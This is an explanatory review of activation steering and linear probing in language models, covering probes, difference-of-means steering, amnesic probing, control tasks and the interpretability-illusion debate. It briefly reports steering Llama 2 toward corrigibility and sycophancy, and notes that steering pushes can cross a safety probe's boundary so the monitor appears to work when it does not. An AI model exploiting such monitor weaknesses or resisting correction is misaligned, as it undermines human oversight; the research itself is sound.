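# Does steering an activation direction reliably control what a language model does with information it encodes?

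## How language models hold information and how steering changes it

Activation steering is a technique for changing what a language model writes by adding a vector to the numbers the model computes while it runs. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave an open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, 144 descriptions of patients in danger mixed with 256 harmless ones. A simple classifier using the model's internal numbers separated the two groups almost perfectly, but the model flagged only 65 of the 144 dangerous cases in its written answers. Steering could be used to push those numbers toward "hazard" so that the model flags more of these cases, but whether this works depends on what the numbers are and what the rest of the model does with them.

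### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, has 28 layers, and its vectors have 3,584 numbers each. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called an activation, and the running vector that the layers add to is called the residual stream.

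Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added, and it does no processing of its own. Attention, one part of each layer, copies information from one token's stream to another's, so the last token of a patient's message can carry information about the whole message. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it and repeats the process.

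This additive design makes steering possible. Later layers process a vector that an experimenter adds like any other contribution to the sum, and it stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. The design is also why researchers look for directions rather than single numbers in the list. No coordinate of the stream has a privileged meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, rotate the model's matrices to match, and get exactly the same outputs from completely different coordinates.

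### Properties as directions

A direction is a vector of length 1 in activation space. The dot product v·h measures how far an activation h extends along a direction v. Calling a property a direction means proposing that this number tracks the property. For example, it might be high when the text is in French and low when it is in English. The idea comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen".

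According to the linear representation hypothesis, language models represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space. The strong form of the hypothesis covers every feature a model uses, and the weak form covers only some. The strong form has known exceptions, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*.

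If the hypothesis holds, an activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Because the directions overlap slightly, the features interfere, and one active feature looks like a slight presence of several others. Steering along one feature's direction can therefore also push the activation slightly along its neighbours' directions.

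"Linear" can also refer to different claims. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separate three: that differences such as "woman" minus "man" and "queen" minus "king" lie along one line, that a linear classifier can measure the concept, and that adding a vector changes the concept without changing other concepts. Steering depends on the third claim, but the evidence that is plentiful and easy to gather supports the second.

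### Reading a property with a linear probe

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. To train one, a researcher runs the model on labelled inputs and saves the activation h at a chosen layer and token. The researcher then fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that sigmoid(w·h + b) is close to 1 for positive examples and close to 0 for negative ones. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training the probe does not change the language model. According to the history in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced the method on image-recognition networks, and others later applied it to language models and to predicting whether statements are true.

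A probe's accuracy is informative only on examples it did not see in training. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. They trained a separate probe on each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer, using four fifths of the pairs and testing on the rest. The best head gave 83.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Basu and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, in which they split the cases into five parts and tested each part with a probe trained on the other four.

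Their probes reached an AUROC between 0.954 and 0.982, depending on the layer. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. At the best layer, a random hazard therefore outscored a random harmless case about 98 times in 100. The share of cases the probe gets right is a different measure, which depends on where one draws the line between "hazard" and "no hazard".

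A poor probe score is harder to interpret than a good one, because the researcher may have tested for the wrong property. Lee and colleagues cite work on a small model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes were only 62–75% accurate at identifying whether a square held a black or a white stone. When the researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", relative to the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%.

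### Steering and erasing, with numbers

The commonest recipe for a steering direction is the difference of means:

d = (average activation on positive examples) − (average activation on negative examples)

Dividing d by its own length gives a direction v of length 1. Steering adds a multiple of it, and erasure removes whatever part of the activation lies along it:

steering: h' = h + αv

erasure: h' = h − (v·h)v

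Suppose activations had only two numbers. Two positive examples have activations (5, 6) and (3, 4), which average to (4, 5). Two negative examples have activations (2, 0) and (0, 2), which average to (1, 1). The difference of means is d = (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). A new activation h = (2, 1) has a component along v of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Steering with α = 5 adds (3, 4) to h, and erasure subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) from h.

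| | Activation | Component along v | Component perpendicular to v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | 2 | −1 |
| Steered, α = 5 | (5, 5) | 7 | −1 |
| Erased | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | −1 |

Both operations are precise in the sense that they leave the perpendicular component unchanged. Along v, the positive examples average 6.4 and the negative ones 1.4. A classifier with its threshold halfway between, at 3.9, would label the original activation negative and the steered one positive. A large enough α guarantees that the label flips, but the model's answer depends on how the later layers respond to the steered activation, (5, 5). Erasure sets the component along v to 0, which in this example is below the average of either group, so an erased activation is not necessarily neutral.

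### Where steering came from

Steering changes a network's output by shifting its internal vectors. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) traces the practice to image generators, in which researchers produced smiling faces by moving along a "smile" direction, and to text systems from 2020 and 2022 that needed new numerical optimisation for each target. The paper introduces a method called activation addition, which doesn't need this optimisation. The researchers ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added the scaled difference to the model's activations as it continued a different text. Given "I hate you because", the unsteered model produced an insult, while the steered model continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

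In the same year, Li and colleagues independently developed inference-time intervention. They ranked attention heads by probe accuracy and shifted the outputs of the best 48 toward truthful answers. On Alpaca, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, a combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) then combined reading and control in one programme that included erasure. They also warned that a method good at reading a representation might not be able to control it.

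*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023; usually cited in later work as Rimsky et al., 2024) introduced contrastive activation addition (CAA), which replaces Turner's single pair of prompts with hundreds. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the answer letter for the behaviour and the other with the letter for its opposite. The researchers record the activations at the answer letter and average the differences between each pair, which cancels out most of what is unrelated to the behaviour.

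The tests covered seven behaviours, with 50 held-out questions for each. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to let people change the system) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, the probability fell from 0.63 to 0.60 when the vector was added and to 0.56 when it was subtracted. The drop of 0.03 on 50 questions may well be noise, but adding the vector did not increase sycophancy as intended.

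### What the experimenter chooses

Two experiments that both "add the truth vector" may have little else in common, starting with the layer where they add it. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and got the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model. Turner and colleagues also got their best results in the middle of the network, which has become the default. But Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found that for factual concepts in Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer model from Google, steering at the middle layer did nothing and only late layers worked.

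Steering methods also differ in which tokens they add the vector to. CAA adds it at every token after the user's prompt, while Basu and colleagues added theirs only at the last token.

Steering strengths can't be compared directly across papers because α has no common unit. CAA doesn't rescale the difference of means, so a multiplier of 1 in the worked example would equal α = 5 with the unit vector. Li and colleagues measure α in standard deviations of the activations along the direction, and settled on values of 15 to 20. Usable strength is limited whatever the unit. Panickssery and colleagues restricted their multipliers because larger ones made the text visibly worse, to both human readers and the model they used as a grader.

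The effect of steering also depends on how the vector is computed. On LLaMA 7B, Li and colleagues compared the difference of means with a probe's weight vector, which separates the classes by design. The probe's vector raised their combined score from 30.5% to 34.8%, and the difference of means raised it to 42.3%. The difference of means also varies with the prompt format. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) computed it from the same examples in seven prompt formats and got vectors whose cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

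With this many settings, anyone who tries enough combinations will find one that looks good on the examples they used. A fair test therefore requires choosing the settings on one set of examples and measuring their effect on another.

### What reliable control would require

A positive average effect is not enough to make steering reliable, because users depend on the individual answers they get. Braun and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 behaviours and found a positive average effect with every prompt format, but the vector moved the model away from the intended answer on roughly a third of test questions.

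In the triage case, reliable control would require the model to flag the 79 hazards it missed, keep flagging the 65 it caught, and still treat harmless messages as harmless. A vector that made the model answer "emergency" to everything would correct all 79 misses but would be useless for triage, because it would also flag every harmless message. The model would also have to keep writing coherent text and doing its other tasks as well as before. The improvement would have to come from this direction in particular, since a random vector of the same size can also change answers, some of them for the better. All of this would have to hold for patients, phrasings and kinds of hazard that weren't used to build the vector, because those are the cases where people would want to use it.

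## Encoded, used and controllable are three different properties

A model encodes a piece of information at some layer if a probe can predict it from that layer's activations on examples it wasn't trained on. The model uses the information if its later computation depends on it, so that changing the information changes the output. The information is controllable along a direction if adding that direction to the activations changes the output as the experimenter intends.

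*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) presents a toy network in which one can check all three properties by hand. The network takes a number x, computes three hidden numbers h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x.

| Hidden number | Encodes x | Network uses it to compute the output | Changing it changes the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | yes | no | no |
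| h₂ | no | no | yes |
| h₃ | yes | yes | yes |

A probe recovers x from h₁ without error, but the output does not depend on h₁. The value of h₂ is 0 for every input, so it holds no information, yet setting h₂ to 1 raises the output by 2.

These properties also separate in language models, though less cleanly. BERT, an early language model from Google, encodes where phrases begin and end, but its word predictions hardly depend on this information. Qwen 3.5 2B uses the language of the prompt, since it mostly answers Chinese prompts in Chinese and English prompts in English, but adding a "Chinese" direction in its early layers has comparatively little effect on the language of its reply. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as naming a word's category, can work even where the answer cannot be decoded with the logit lens,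 which applies the model's own final output step to an earlier activation. A trained probe might still find the information there, because the logit lens is only one fixed way of decoding activations.

### Six premises between reading and control

Suppose a probe reads "hazard" from a model's activations, and someone concludes that adding the hazard vector will make the model flag hazards reliably. The argument needs six premises:

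1. The information is decodable along a direction v.
2. The model's later layers read the information along v.
3. Adding αv does to those layers what a real change in the information would do.
4. The effect comes from v, and not from any push of that size.
5. The model's other abilities survive.
6. All of this holds across inputs, and not only on average.

A good probe score supports only premise 1. Premise 2 can still fail because a probe uses whatever separates its training classes, whether or not the model relies on it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested this on a probe for true and false statements. It split the probe's direction into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The features closest to the probe's direction were not the ones that drove the model's behaviour. Selecting features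 by both closeness and activity flipped the behaviour nearly three times as often as selecting by closeness alone. *Centered Ablation* (2026) found that the direction that best separated the classes was the least effective one to erase. There are geometric reasons to expect such mismatches.

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) defines an exact test of premise 3 for models that control robots. The experimenter changes the input so that the property really changes, and records what the model does. The experimenter then restores the original input, steers until the probe's output matches the new value, and measures how far the model's actions differ from those that the real change produced. Few steering experiments on language models make this comparison, although a pair of matched prompts can supply the two inputs it needs.

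Premise 4 requires control directions, such as random vectors of the same length. Premises 5 and 6 concern the quality of the result, and premise 6 is the one that failed in Braun and colleagues' Llama 2 experiments.

Someone who only wants a change in behaviour could skip premises 1 to 3 and measure the result directly. But the vector might work through a mechanism unrelated to the encoded information, in which case the probe would give no reason to expect the vector to work on untested inputs.

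### What a probe's accuracy leaves open

A high probe score is not enough to establish premise 1, because a probe can learn a task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes do this. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For a control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that tag in every sentence, so "the" might always count as a plural noun. Grammatical knowledge doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, so it describes the probe, not a steering effect.

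| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part-of-speech accuracy (%) | Random-tag accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes look the same if compared only on part-of-speech accuracy. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the large nonlinear probe was slightly more accurate with random labels (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%). Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that this may be because the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer.

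The method assumes that the representation cannot encode random labels, so any success in predicting them comes from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its part-of-speech score, although other tests suggested that the probe learned little. If the representation helps a probe learn random labels, a high score on them reflects both the representation and the probe.

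Researchers have since adapted control tasks to test for other shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying an activation from a chain of written reasoning recovers the right answer. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. One control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. This suggests that the probes detect information beyond position, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

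### Removing a property to see whether the model needs it

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses an encoded property by removing it from the model's final activations. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property from those activations, erased the directions the classifier relied on, and repeated this with new classifiers until none did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the altered activations. Since any damage to the activations can hurt prediction, they separately removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

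Before any removal, BERT predicted 94.0–94.1% of words correctly. The task was easy because it could see the words.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
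| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes identified phrase boundaries well above the 59% accuracy that guessing gives, but removing this information from BERT did not hurt its word prediction. Removing coarse parts of speech lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 for removing random directions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much removing the property hurt word prediction (p = 0.871), though six is a small sample for detecting a correlation.

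The random control matters most for grammatical relations. Elazar and colleagues count these as important because removing them lowered accuracy by 87 points. But BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random ones lowered accuracy nearly as much, so only about 5 of the 87 points are specific to grammatical relations.

Whether a model uses information also depends on the task and the kind of word it is predicting. When BERT had to guess hidden words, removing information about phrase boundaries lowered its accuracy slightly more than the random control did. Accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.9% for phrase starts and to 56.2% for phrase ends, compared with 57.5% and 57.3% for the random controls. Removing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy on hidden determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on hidden nouns only from 43% to 34%.

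The method leaves behind any information that a linear classifier can't find, and it may remove properties that correlate with the target. Later layers can also rebuild an erased property, so erasing it at one layer doesn't mean that the model has to do without it. After Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy.

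### A direction that a probe can read but that barely moves the answer

Amnesic probing removes encoded information to test whether a model uses it. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) instead tested whether adding a direction to a model's activations controls its behavior, and they mostly failed to find such control. They studied the realization effect, a finding about human gamblers and investors. People tend to take more risk after a loss on paper, while the position is still open, and less after they have settled the loss.

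Walsh and Barkett wrote matched pairs of prompts, one describing an outcome as open and the other as settled. They computed a direction from 756 pairs by taking the difference between the two versions' mean activations at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google. The direction carried over to new prompts. The settled version scored higher along it in 91.1% of 756 validation pairs and in 80.6% of the 324 casino and investment pairs they used to test behaviour.

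These 324 pairs gave 648 test prompts. Each prompt asked for two whole numbers, the next wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk preference from 1 to 5. The researchers added the direction at the last token, using positive strengths to push toward "settled" and negative strengths to push toward "open". They compared each steered answer with the unsteered answer to the same prompt.

| Strength | Prompts with usable answers | Mean change in wager (francs) | Mean change in risk preference | Median change in either |
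|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 478 | +11.80 | +0.094 | 0 |
| +50 | 476 | +7.24 | +0.013 | 0 |
| +75 | 483 | +8.21 | −0.025 | 0 |
| +100 | 478 | +15.24 | −0.050 | 0 |
| +150 | 473 | +12.80 | −0.080 | 0 |

If the direction controlled wagers, reversing its sign should reverse the change in wagers. But the mean wager rose slightly at every strength, including −50, and the median change was always zero. The result for risk preference is a little less clear-cut, because its mean falls steadily as the push toward "settled" grows, as one would predict from human losses. However, the mean varies by only 0.17 points on a five-point scale, and Walsh and Barkett report no confidence intervals, so this is at most weak evidence of an effect and falls far short of showing control.

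At strength −50, 222 of the 648 responses also broke the required format, which was exactly two whole numbers. Failures were more common for prompts written by Claude Sonnet (106 of 216) than for those written by GPT-5.4 (46 of 216). Analyzing only the correctly formatted answers led to the same conclusion, but that leaves out the prompts on which the model followed the instructions worst.

Premise 1 holds because the direction is decodable. Walsh and Barkett think the most likely explanation for the failure is that the direction tracks the meaning of "open" and "settled", while the choice of a number depends on other things, such as learned defaults. A further analysis without steering supports this explanation. Within each pair, they compared how far the two versions differed along the direction with how far the model's answers differed. The correlations were 0.072 for wagers and 0.001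 for risk preference. Real changes in the prompt therefore didn't move the answers in step with the direction either, which makes it more likely that premise 2 failed than that steering failed to imitate a real change.

The experiment can't rule out a problem with the steering itself. Walsh and Barkett steered one layer at one token, and the earlier tokens still described the original scenario. They also tested whether steering changed the model's answer to a direct question about whether the outcome was realized or on paper. The share of "realized" answers went from 12.0% at −100 to 14.0% without steering and 19.8% at +100, so steering had some effect in the intended direction. But the unsteered model was right only 52% of the time, and some of the prompts mistakenly contained the instructions twice. The case against premise 2 would be much stronger if steering had strongly changed the model's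 answer to this question but not its wagers.

Other null results also need a check that the behaviour could have changed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a truth signal that a linear readout recovers perfectly, but small pushes along it had no orderly effect. The model's rate of truthful answers in that setting was already zero, so the experiment could detect only an increase, and the pushes were at most 8.6% of the typical length of an activation. Still, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites reports of a gap between reading and steering in several domains, including agents that fail to act on information a probe decodes with an AUROC of 0.99.

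### A direction that does control the output

Steering works much better on the language a model writes in. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) found directions that switched this language in seven models from four families, with about 1 to 27 billion parameters. At each layer, Srivastav ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, on parallel sentences in two languages and kept the component that best separated the languages. Srivastav then tested the directions on a different collection of texts.

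In Qwen 3.5 2B, steering English prompts toward Chinese at layer 18 produced output in which 99.4% of the characters were Chinese. A random vector of the same length produced 2.7%. Steering Chinese prompts toward English cut the share of Chinese characters to 0.1%, compared with 86.6% with the random vector and 89.0% with no steering. This is strong evidence for premise 4 in this model. In some larger Qwen models, random vectors also shifted Chinese prompts noticeably toward English, so the effect of steering has to be compared with that of a random vector, not with zero.

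Srivastav measures steering strength in units of the average distance between the two languages along the direction, so a strength of 1 is about the size of a real change of language. The figures above come from a strength of 5, far beyond a real change. But steering Spanish prompts toward Chinese at layer 20 reached full control at a strength of 1, with little repetition. This result is better evidence that the push resembles a real change of language, as premise 3 requires.

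Premise 5 holds only at moderate steering strengths. Srivastav tried to make Qwen 3.5 2B reason in Chinese on 200 school science questions, with the following results.

| Condition | Reasoning in Chinese (%) | Valid final answer (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 |
| Prompt asking for Chinese | 70.5 | 99.0 | 85.5 |
| Moderate steering | 98.0 | 87.0 | 80.5 |
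| Strong steering | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With moderate steering, 92.5% of the valid answers were correct, so most of the loss came from formatting. Strong steering controlled the output language perfectly but produced no usable answers. Steering can also change an answer's content. When asked in Chinese about the committee that tried to reach Bob Dylan, the unsteered model correctly wrote that Dylan won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature. After steering at layer 18 with strength 2, it wrote in fluent English that he had never won it.

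As for premise 6, the effect appears in every model, but no single setting works for all of them, and the best layers differ between models and language pairs. Across all the layers and strengths tested on Qwen 3.5 9B, 82.5% of outputs switched to English without heavy repetition, but only 6.6% switched successfully to Chinese. Very strong steering in late layers eventually broke the text in every model that Srivastav swept in full.

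Language also has advantages as a steering target that "settled or open" lacks. Almost every word of a reply depends on it, and success is easy to measure by counting characters. The model also already switches language when asked, so steering here strengthens an existing control. A simple prompt got Chinese replies to English prompts 83% of the time, compared with 90% for steering and 95% for both together.

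### Why adding a direction works more often than removing it

Srivastav also erased the language direction while the same Qwen model answered Chinese prompts. Erasing it at early and middle layers left the output close to its original 89% Chinese, although adding the direction at layer 18 had switched the output language almost completely. Only erasing it at the last layer made a large difference, cutting the Chinese share to 17.6%.

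The size of the change is part of the explanation. Srivastav's version of erasure sets the component along the direction to its average over both languages, which moves a typical Chinese activation about halfway to English. Steering at strength 5 moves it five times the full distance.

The other part is that a model often holds the same information in several places. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that models adopt, gives this as its reason for steering features instead of erasing them. Erasing one feature leaves any others that carry the same information, and the model can also recover the information from other tokens through attention. In a preliminary check, erasing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour tied to it. Similarly, BERT's later layers rebuilt the part-of-speech information that Elazar and colleagues had erased.

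Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient for a behaviour, and erasing it tests whether it is necessary, as *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) puts it for a model's refusals. A direction can be sufficient without being necessary, like either of two light switches wired in parallel. With both off, turning on either one lights the lamp, but with both on, turning one off changes nothing. Both results are limited to the conditions tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, notes that another feature might compensate on different inputs, and that an added direction may bypass the computation that normally produces the feature.

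A direction can pass both tests. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports one that produced "derailed" replies when added. Erasing it at all 80 layers, so that later layers could not write it back, removed most of the derailments, though 9 and 5 remained in the two halves of the test. Erasing a random direction changed the wording of 42 and 44 of 50 replies but preserved the behaviour. Srivastav's experiment has no such control, so we can't be sure how much of the shift to English at the last layer comes from losing the language direction and how much from a general tendency to fall back on English after any disturbance.

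Srivastav therefore describes the language direction as causally useful but not strictly necessary. Sufficiency matters most for controlling the output, while necessity matters more for removing a dangerous behaviour or learning whether the model normally relies on the direction.

### Changing behaviour through a pathway the model does not use

Sufficiency has a weakness of its own, which the toy network from the start of this section shows exactly. Makelov and colleagues studied activation patching along a direction, a relative of steering that takes its strength from a second input. The experimenter runs the model on input A, and then on input B with the component along v set to its value from A:

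h′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

Let A be x = 5 and B be x = 1, so that h_A = (5, 0, 5) and h_B = (1, 0, 1). Patching along h₃, which carries the signal, changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching along h₁ does nothing because the output ignores it, and patching along h₂ does nothing because it is 0 for both inputs. However, patching along v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), halfway between h₁ and h₂, gives the activation (3, 2, 1). This patch uses the variation in h₁ to activate h₂, which is normally inactive. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as when patching along h₃, so the output alone can't distinguish the two patches.

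Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model continues with "Mary". To do this, the model needs information about which name came first. The researchers trained a direction to carry this information inside the eighth layer's MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Earlier work had found that this MLP plays no significant role in the task. At least three quarters of the dimensions inside it cannot affect the rest of the model.

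| What they patched | Reduction in the model's preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect when Makelov and colleagues removed a part that provably has no effect on the output, which should have changed nothing. Replacing the whole MLP activation, which contains the direction, did not produce the effect either. They could also find an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. The residual-stream direction passed the same tests. The researchers therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, which everything at a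 token must pass through, and checking more than the final output.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that real activations nearly always vary along some disconnected directions, so a direction that faithfully describes the model will often have a disconnected part too. Losing the effect after removing that part would then prove little. They apply this test to h₃ in the toy network. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5. h₃ therefore fails the test, although it is the one direction that everyone agrees is real.

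The patching formula requires a vector of length 1, so (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is shorter, must be rescaled. The patched activation is then (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so h₃ passes the test. The misleading direction also passes, because a network with a single output has only one direction that affects that output. The toy network therefore shows that the test can pass a bad direction, but not that it rejects good ones.

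Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers in a task that GPT-2 gets right more than 90% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that models often combine several components, so one that consistently closes half the gap is significant even if it rarely flips the answer alone. Makelov and colleagues also reported the effect for facts, such as making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues respond that each of those directions was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may only produce one particular answer.

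The two groups agree on more than the titles suggest. Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and got nearly the same results. Intervening on the residual stream flipped about 70% of answers, compared with 4% for the MLP. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, which Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) published under the same title. The groups disagree about whether a pathway that becomes active only under intervention counts as part of how the model works. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the toy network's coordinates makes the "illusory" direction the real one, and their argument depends on treating the MLP as a natural unit with its own function.

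Steering with a difference of means avoids this problem in the toy network because the average of h₂ is the same for every group of inputs, so the vector has no component along it. This is not guaranteed in large language models, because their later layers are not linear and a strong push can take them into states that ordinary text never produces. The LessWrong post *a necessity check for linear safety probes* describes the resulting risk for safety monitors. A large enough push along a direction that merely correlates with the property can carry the activation across a decision boundary. The probe's AUROC stays high and steering appears to work, although the model does not normally use the direction.

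## Why a direction that can be read may not work for steering

A researcher fits a probe to separate two groups of activations, without using the model's later layers. Steering along the probe's direction may have little effect on those layers or make the model produce the wrong words, or the layers may also use that direction for something else. Premise 2 can therefore fail for a very accurate probe, such as the hazard probe in the triage case.

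### The best direction for reading includes a correction for noise

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n. The signal s averages +1 for hazardous messages and −1 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group. The noise n is unrelated to hazards and has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. x₁ alone is a poor indicator of hazard because the noise is larger than the signal, but x₁ − x₂ equals s exactly. A good probe therefore reads along (1, −1), even though x₂ alone carries no information about hazards.

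For two bell-shaped groups with the same spread, the best linear classifier has the weights w = Σ⁻¹δ. Here δ is the difference of means, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies within a group and how much the two vary together. In the example:

δ = (2, 0)

Σ = [4.25, 4; 4, 4] and Σ⁻¹ = [4, −4; −4, 4.25]

w = Σ⁻¹δ = (8, −8)

| Direction | AUROC when used as a probe | Push that raises x₁ − x₂ by 2 | Change in x₁ | Change in x₂ |
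|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, (1, 0) | 0.75 | (2, 0) | +2 | 0 |
| Probe, (1, −1) | 0.998 | (1, −1) | +1 | −1 |

A real change from harmless to hazardous adds (2, 0) to the activations on average. A push along the probe direction raises the probe's score by the same amount, but the activations end up in a different place. If later layers use x₁ to detect hazard, the push gives them only half of the real change in x₁. If some other computation uses x₂, perhaps to set the reply's length, the push disturbs that computation too.

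However, later layers might subtract x₂ from x₁, as the probe does. Both pushes would then have the same effect on the hazard signal, and the push along the probe would be shorter (1.4 against 2). The algebra is a reason to expect the difference of means to steer better, but whether it does depends on what the later layers read.

Haufe and colleagues described the same distinction in 2014 for brain recordings. Their rule is to multiply a probe's weights by the covariance of all the activations, and Sadeghi and Becker (2026) apply it to language models in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. In the example, this turns (8, −8) into (10, 0), which points along the difference of means again. The ordinary angle between a probe and a steering vector can mislead, since it is 45 degrees here even though both vectors concern the same signal. Park, Choe and Veitch relate the two kinds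 of vector through a different way of measuring angles, which they call a causal inner product.

### Testing directions between the probe and the difference of means

Li and colleagues' comparison on LLaMA 7B, in which the difference of means beat the probe's weights, tested only two directions. According to Sadeghi and Becker, Marks and Tegmark's work on true and false statements also found that the difference of means can steer better. Sadeghi and Becker instead tested a whole range of directions:

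w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ, rescaled to length 1

The matrix I leaves vectors unchanged, and λ sets how much of the noise correction to keep. The formula gives the probe above when λ is near 0 and the difference of means when λ is very large. Sadeghi and Becker measure λ in units of τ, the average variance per number. In the two-number example, λ = τ gives the direction (1, −0.49), and λ = 10τ gives (1, −0.09).

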